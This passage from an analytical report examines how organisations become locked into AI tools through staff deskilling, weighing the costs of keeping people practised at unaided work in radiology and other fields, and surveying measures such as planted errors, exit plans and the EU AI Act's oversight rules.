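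Only the accountants and the Norwegian doctors are known to have continued the work unaided for long, and they had opposite experiences. The accountants' software had done almost the whole task for years. The doctors had used AI for only months, and they still steered the camera and judged each growth themselves. Longer use and greater automation would both be expected to cause more loss of skill among the accountants, but two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

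Models of skill loss predict how much worse a tool must get before its users go back to working without it. None of the cases tests this prediction, because the users didn't choose to give up the tool after it got worse. Managers, governments or researchers took it away, or a faulty update made it unavailable, usually while it was still useful.

### Why a planned replacement reveals little about unaided work

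Suppose an intelligence office could analyse 200 reports a day before it had AI, and now analyses 1,000. Its managers replace one AI model with another over six months, and output dips to 900 for a few weeks before returning to 1,000. The analysts might still be able to do 200 a day without AI, or they might have lost most of their skill and be able to do only 40. The dip would be the same in either case, because the office never depended on their unaided work during the switch.

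A planned replacement also leaves the hardest cases untested, because managers can keep the old model running until the new one works and can move the easiest tasks first. The Pentagon's memo allowed exemptions for tasks where no viable alternative existed, and those tasks would have shown the most about dependence. The reports of staff going back to Excel are more informative than the figure of 90%, but they don't include how much longer the work took or how many mistakes the staff made.

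A short outage forces people to work unaided, but it can make an organisation look less dependent on the tool than it is. Suppose a radiology department receives 200 scans a day and can read 210 with AI or 150 without it. After one day without AI, it has 50 unread scans, which it clears within five days of the AI's return. After 30 days without AI, it has 1,500 unread scans and needs 150 days to clear them. Managers who had seen only the one-day outage might reasonably think the department could cope with a longer one.

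The same outage can also make a permanent return to working without the tool look harder than it would be. On the first day, staff are out of practice and may not know everything the tool did for them, as happened at the accounting firm. Over time, they can relearn the work, and managers can hire people or change the rota. An exit plan therefore needs figures for how much work staff can do safely on the first day without the tool and how much they can do after several months of practice. Testing the firm's staff could have provided both figures, but the researchers had only interviews.

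## When is lock-in worth preventing, and what prevents it?

An organisation that wants to be able to stop using a tool has to keep some of its staff in practice at working without it. The organisation pays for this every year, even if it never has to stop using the tool. For some skills, the benefit isn't worth the cost.

### The case for letting a skill go

Surgeons have already let some skills fade. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry about younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery and didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some keyhole operations still have to be converted to open surgery. But Chehade has good reason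 to worry less, because surgeons found another way to handle many of the failures that had made the old skill necessary.

Keeping a skill in use can also harm patients if the tool outperforms unaided staff. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 141 more cancers per 100,000 women than having two radiologists read each mammogram without it. If a programme screening 100,000 women had two radiologists read a tenth of its mammograms without AI to stay in practice, it would find about 14 fewer cancers at screening and need about 9,200 more readings. Some of those 14 women would learn of their cancer later, when it is harder to treat.

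The skill loss might also turn out to be small or never happen, so a hospital could spend heavily on preventing it for little or no benefit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the field evidence for deskilling by AI rests mainly on the contested Polish colonoscopy study, while meta-analyses of earlier technologies suggest otherwise.

Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) accepts that some deskilling is harmless and asks how much is appropriate in each setting. Its two examples of skills worth keeping are pilots' ability to land by hand and surgeons' ability to finish an operation if the robot fails. In both cases, the work can't wait for a repair.

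### Why a hospital might still need the skill

A tool can stop working, as when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn and every customer lost access on the same day. A tool can also keep working but get worse, because the patients, the equipment or the software has changed. It can take years for cancer registry data to show that a screening tool has started to miss more cancers, but radiologists who can still read mammograms unaided might notice within weeks.

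Errors are harder to notice when every hospital uses the same tool. Suppose 100 hospitals are split evenly among ten tools, and a faulty update makes one tool miss more cancers. Comparing the ten hospitals that use it with the other 90 could expose the problem. If all 100 hospitals use the faulty tool, the only comparison left is with people who work without it.

It is also hard to predict which skills will become unnecessary. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon displace radiologists. But Theo Zanos, who leads work on AI at the American hospital group Northwell Health, is quoted by Tanner as saying that hospitals now lack radiologists "more than ever". A country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have made its shortage much worse.

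One organisation can abandon a skill at little risk while others keep it, but if they all abandon it, nobody is left to teach it. The US Naval Academy ended its full course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the stars) in the late 1990s. It brought back short lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite navigation. This was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

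### Is practice worth its cost?

Suppose a radiology department has 20 radiologists who read 200 scans a day with AI. Each spends two hours a month reading old scans without it. At £100 an hour, this practice costs £48,000 a year.

On days when the AI is unavailable, practised radiologists miss a serious finding in 10 of every 1,000 scans, and unpractised ones in 15. Practice therefore prevents five misses per 1,000 scans, or one a day. If each miss costs £20,000 in harm to the patient, extra treatment and compensation, the yearly value of practice is

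days without AI × scans per day × misses prevented per scan × £20,000

With these figures, practice pays for itself if the department expects to be without AI for more than 2.4 days a year. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Days a year on which practice helps | Scans to read per day | Misses prevented per 1,000 scans | Yearly value of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
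| A one-day outage every year | 1 | 200 | 5 | £20,000 |
| Also a 5% chance each year of losing the AI for 100 days | 6 | 200 | 5 | £120,000 |
| The same risks, but unpractised radiologists recover their skill after 30 days | 2.5 | 200 | 5 | £50,000 |
| The same risks, but other hospitals can take three-quarters of the scans | 6 | 50 | 5 | £30,000 |
| The same risks, but practice makes less difference | 6 | 200 | 1 | £24,000 |

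These figures are invented, but they show which inputs a real department would need. Short outages contribute little to the value, which depends mostly on the small chance of a long withdrawal and on how quickly people relearn. There are almost no statistics on the chance of a long withdrawal, and the colonoscopy studies didn't measure how quickly people relearn.

If other hospitals can take most of the scans, it isn't worth spending £48,000 to keep all 20 radiologists in practice. Keeping seven in practice costs about £17,000 and can still be worthwhile, because they could probably read the remaining 50 scans a day, even at a slower pace.

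Practice may also help radiologists catch the AI's errors while it is working, and this could matter more than the benefit during outages. If practice leads them to catch one extra serious error in every 10,000 scans, that is about seven a year, worth £146,000. The department would then gain from practice even if the AI never had an outage.

The hospital pays for the practice, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed finding. If the hospital bears only £5,000 of the £20,000, and practice helps only during outages, the break-even point rises from 2.4 days a year to 9.6. A hospital that counts only its own costs could therefore choose too little practice, which is an argument for regulation.

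### Keeping people in practice

No clinical trial has yet shown that any strategy prevents deskilling, according to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*. The evidence for each measure therefore comes from other kinds of study, other professions or models.

The obvious remedy is regular work without the tool. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill failure to treat in principle, because people can resume the lost practice and assessments reveal the decline. But assessments reveal it only if people take them without the tool. The accounting firm's managers saw no errors for years because the software was doing the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing years of practice records, which people could produce with AI, with the same people's results on tests that prohibit it.

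*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with AI and work without it. The colonoscopy studies are the closest to a field test of this, and their results conflict. Both the Polish and the Japanese doctors alternated, but only the Polish doctors got worse. If they did worse because they were used to waiting for the AI's green box, an occasional unaided day may be too short to break the habit. A hospital could test this by comparing scattered unaided days with unaided blocks of several weeks.

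Lambiotte's model gives another reason to have some people work without AI. In the model, lock-in is less likely if people sometimes choose at random instead of copying colleagues. A few people who regularly work without AI, whatever their colleagues do, could have a similar effect, because the others would always have someone working that way to copy.

#### Simulation

Simulation lets people practise without putting anyone at risk. The best evidence that the frequency of practice matters comes from resuscitation training. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 15% of those who practised yearly. The study tested a physical skill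 and did not involve AI, but it suggests that an annual refresher may not be enough for a skill that people rarely use.

For a radiologist, a simulator can be as simple as a set of old scans with known outcomes, so the main thing it requires is her time. But she will probably do better on it than in her normal work, because she knows there are cancers to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half of the women had cancer. A hospital that used the 12% figure to plan for an outage would badly underestimate how many cancers its radiologists would miss.

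#### Feedback on how people use AI

Software can also encourage people to do more of the work themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fraction arithmetic online and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave general guidance, and the full answer if asked. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Some could also earn 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

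The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for full answers. It also raised the odds of success in the unaided test by 51%, which would raise a 50% chance of getting a question right to about 60%. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

This was a preregistered, randomised experiment, so it is good evidence that feedback can work. Feedback is also cheap, and nobody loses access to the AI. But the participants practised school arithmetic and took the test soon afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would preserve a radiologist's skill over five years. A hospital could try sending each radiologist a monthly message showing how often she opened the AI's finding before forming her own view.

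Developers can stop an AI assistant from giving full answers. Maier and colleagues cite a field experiment in which this restriction prevented the loss that high-school students suffered after practising with unrestricted ChatGPT. They also warn that it can discourage weaker learners and that people may find ways around it.

#### Support for people who return to unaided work

People who give up a tool do badly at first, and in Lambiotte's model most go back to it before they have relearned the work. Training that speeds up relearning therefore makes it easier to return to working without the tool.

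Lock-in depends on how fast people relearn compared with how often they reconsider. A hospital might therefore do as much good by asking returning radiologists to commit to several months, without productivity targets, as by teaching them twice as fast. The closest field evidence that training helps comes from the accounting firm's compulsory courses and workshops, but there was no comparison group, and recovery still took years.

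Models give different results for tools that keep users engaged in the work. In Lambiotte's model, such a tool slows the loss of skill, so a temporary price cut has to last longer to lock a group in, but the return threshold stays the same. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, preserving practice raises the lowest level skill can fall to, which makes lock-in less likely and can prevent it.

The models differ because Lambiotte assumes that an engaged user's skill eventually falls to zero, while Frigerio and colleagues assume that it levels off. Researchers could find out which is right by testing the same people's unaided performance for several years. Even if skill levels off, diagnostic tools might have to preserve nearly all of it to rule out lock-in. By the approximate formula of Frigerio and colleagues, with ρ at 1 and no crowding, the bistable range runs from 0.5 to 1 if skill can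 fall to zero, and from 0.9 to 1 if people always keep 80% of their skill.

Surprisingly, more varied AI output can make a return harder in this model, because AI-assisted work then keeps more of its value when many people use AI. In one example, more varied output lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65, but the adoption threshold only from 0.96 to 0.95. Frigerio and colleagues stress that this doesn't make uniform output desirable. The result also applies mainly to work that people value for its originality. Hospitals should still want their tools to make different mistakes, so that they don't all miss the same cancers.

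### Keeping checks independent

One way to make people think for themselves is to hide the AI's answer until they have recorded their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar designs by asking 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less.

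People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may also reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Requiring people to answer first is therefore most useful where the AI's mistakes are more dangerous than the person's.

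If doctors must reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's, the time lost depends on how the tool saves work. In the MASAI trial, AI saved work mainly by removing the second reader from most mammograms. The remaining reader could record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks, and the programme would keep nearly all of that saving. A tool that drafts whole reports saves time because nobody has to write them, so the same rule would cancel much of its benefit.

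Forming an independent opinion also takes time. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (UK Government Communications, 2025) warns that people can't oversee AI well without enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or confidence to challenge it. A radiologist with one minute per scan may click "normal" just to make the AI's answer appear.

#### Planted errors

Planted errors can reveal whether people are really checking an AI's output. Airports already do something similar, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags and then tells the screener they were planted. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues shows that researchers can also add test cases to a hospital's normal work. To test checks on AI, the hospital would pair some of these test scans with a wrong AI finding.

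A manager can learn a lot from a few planted errors. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of them, she has a 4% chance of missing two in a row, so doing so is good evidence that something is wrong. If 1 case in 100 contains a planted error, the manager would need about 200 cases to get that evidence. Without planted errors, the manager wouldn't know which cases contained a mistake, and if the tool were rarely wrong, would need to see thousands of cases pass without an objection to get similar evidence.

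If a department reads 73,000 scans a year, adding cases with planted errors equal to 1% of that number would take about 12 hours of reading time at a minute each, plus the time to prepare them. It is less clear that planted errors make people more alert. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers when half of the cases were positive, but a hospital could never plant that many.

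#### Visible verification

Colleagues who skip checks make it more tempting to do the same, so managers might try to make careful work easier to see. Biswas simulated this with a poor AI, hard tasks, and people who could already see when their contacts accepted answers unchecked:

| Change | Tasks on which people verified the AI's answer | Average loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
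| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People also see when their contacts verify | 100% | 0.07 |
| Unchecked use has less influence on others | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verification costs three-quarters less | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that making checks easier is the weakest of these measures because it doesn't counter the social pressure to skip them. But the comparison is uneven, since the simulation gave visible checking more than three times as much influence on people as visible unchecked use. Weaker settings produced only a partial recovery. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis for a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking also affected overreliance more than any other factor.

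Nobody seems to have tested public displays of checks in a workplace, where people might also learn to appear careful without checking properly. Choosing such displays over software that makes checks quicker would therefore be premature. A department could make a display more reliable by showing how many planted errors the whole team caught.

### Keeping a way out

Skilled people can't return to unaided work if the organisation has cut their posts or can't operate without the supplier. Most measures against this have had some use in the field but haven't been tested in controlled studies.

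| Measure | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | Salaries and time for practice | Calculations from the MASAI trial's workload |
| Second supplier | Two contracts and two sets of technical work | The Pentagon's replacement of Claude |
| Exit plan | Staff time to write, test and update it | The accounting firm's troubles without one |
| Trial with an end date | Loss of a useful tool for a while | The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, and models |
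| Rehearsed shutdown | Slower work during the rehearsal | Reports of records outages in hospitals |

Hospitals could share reserve staff to save money. If each of ten hospitals needs five extra radiologists when its AI fails, and the failures are rare and unrelated, a shared pool of five or ten would usually be enough. But if all ten use the same tool and the supplier withdraws it, they need 50 at once. A shared reserve therefore works much better when the hospitals use different suppliers.

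A second supplier makes it easier to leave the first, but does nothing to preserve staff's ability to work without AI. It protects against errors only if the two tools make different mistakes, which the hospital can check by running both on the same old scans.

An exit plan should list everything the tool does, because staff may lose track of its tasks, as the accountants did. It should also specify who will do each task and how many cases they can handle on the first day. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires European banks to write and test exit plans for critical technology suppliers, so such plans are practical for large organisations.

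With an end date, managers have to justify bringing the tool back rather than removing it. In the threshold model, taking the tool away from everybody also resets use to zero, below the tipping point. The hospital could then bring it back if the trial results justified it. The plan works only if the hospital keeps its second readers and its old rota until the trial ends. The Norwegian clinics removed their AI on schedule, which shows that the plan is workable, but they had used it for only a few months.

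Written procedures need rehearsals too, because staff don't always follow them in a real outage. The safest way to rehearse the loss of AI is to leave it running but hide its output until staff have made their own judgements. For example, radiologists could read a day's scans unaided, then check the software's findings before anyone tells the patients their results. Patients keep most of the tool's protection, and the hospital learns how many scans its radiologists can read without it and what they miss. Rehearsals lasting several weeks would also show how quickly the radiologists improve.

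### What regulators require

No major regulator seems to require organisations that use AI to keep measuring how well their staff work without it. Aviation and nuclear regulators come closest, with tests in which people must work without some older forms of automation.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The alert was advice, but US rules also require regular proficiency checks in which an airline pilot must fly at least one instrument approach by hand with a simulated engine failure. These checks measure a form of unaided performance, but they mainly cover the manual skills that pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment had kept fairly well, and test less of the mental work that gave them more trouble.

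American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Their training must include manual control of important equipment during startup and shutdown. These rules show that a regulator can require regular tests of rarely used skills, although they are older than modern AI and operators still use computer displays during the tests.

Medical rules mostly set minimum amounts of experience. A radiologist who reads mammograms in the United States must read at least 960 every two years, and readings with AI count. American regulators often ask makers of detection software to compare radiologists' performance with and without it, but the makers do this before the software goes on sale, not at each hospital that buys it. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must hold at least two emergency exercises a year, though these need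 not involve the loss of AI. Britain's breast screening programme has a better starting point in PERFORMS, a scheme in which readers assess sets of difficult test mammograms and compare their results with colleagues'. If readers continued to do this without AI after hospitals adopted it, the programme would have a long record of unaided performance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in transport and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

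These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Industrial machinery will mostly come under its own safety rules instead, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

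The July amendments also softened a duty that already applied to users of AI in general. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and need only take measures to support their learning, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether they can do the task without AI. A hospital might therefore meet the competence requirement with a training course on how to use the software.

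One transitional rule could encourage hospitals to keep old tools. Legal 500 explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A supplier could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving an old model largely unchanged, and a private hospital that kept the model would have no duty under the Act to check whether the people overseeing it were competent.
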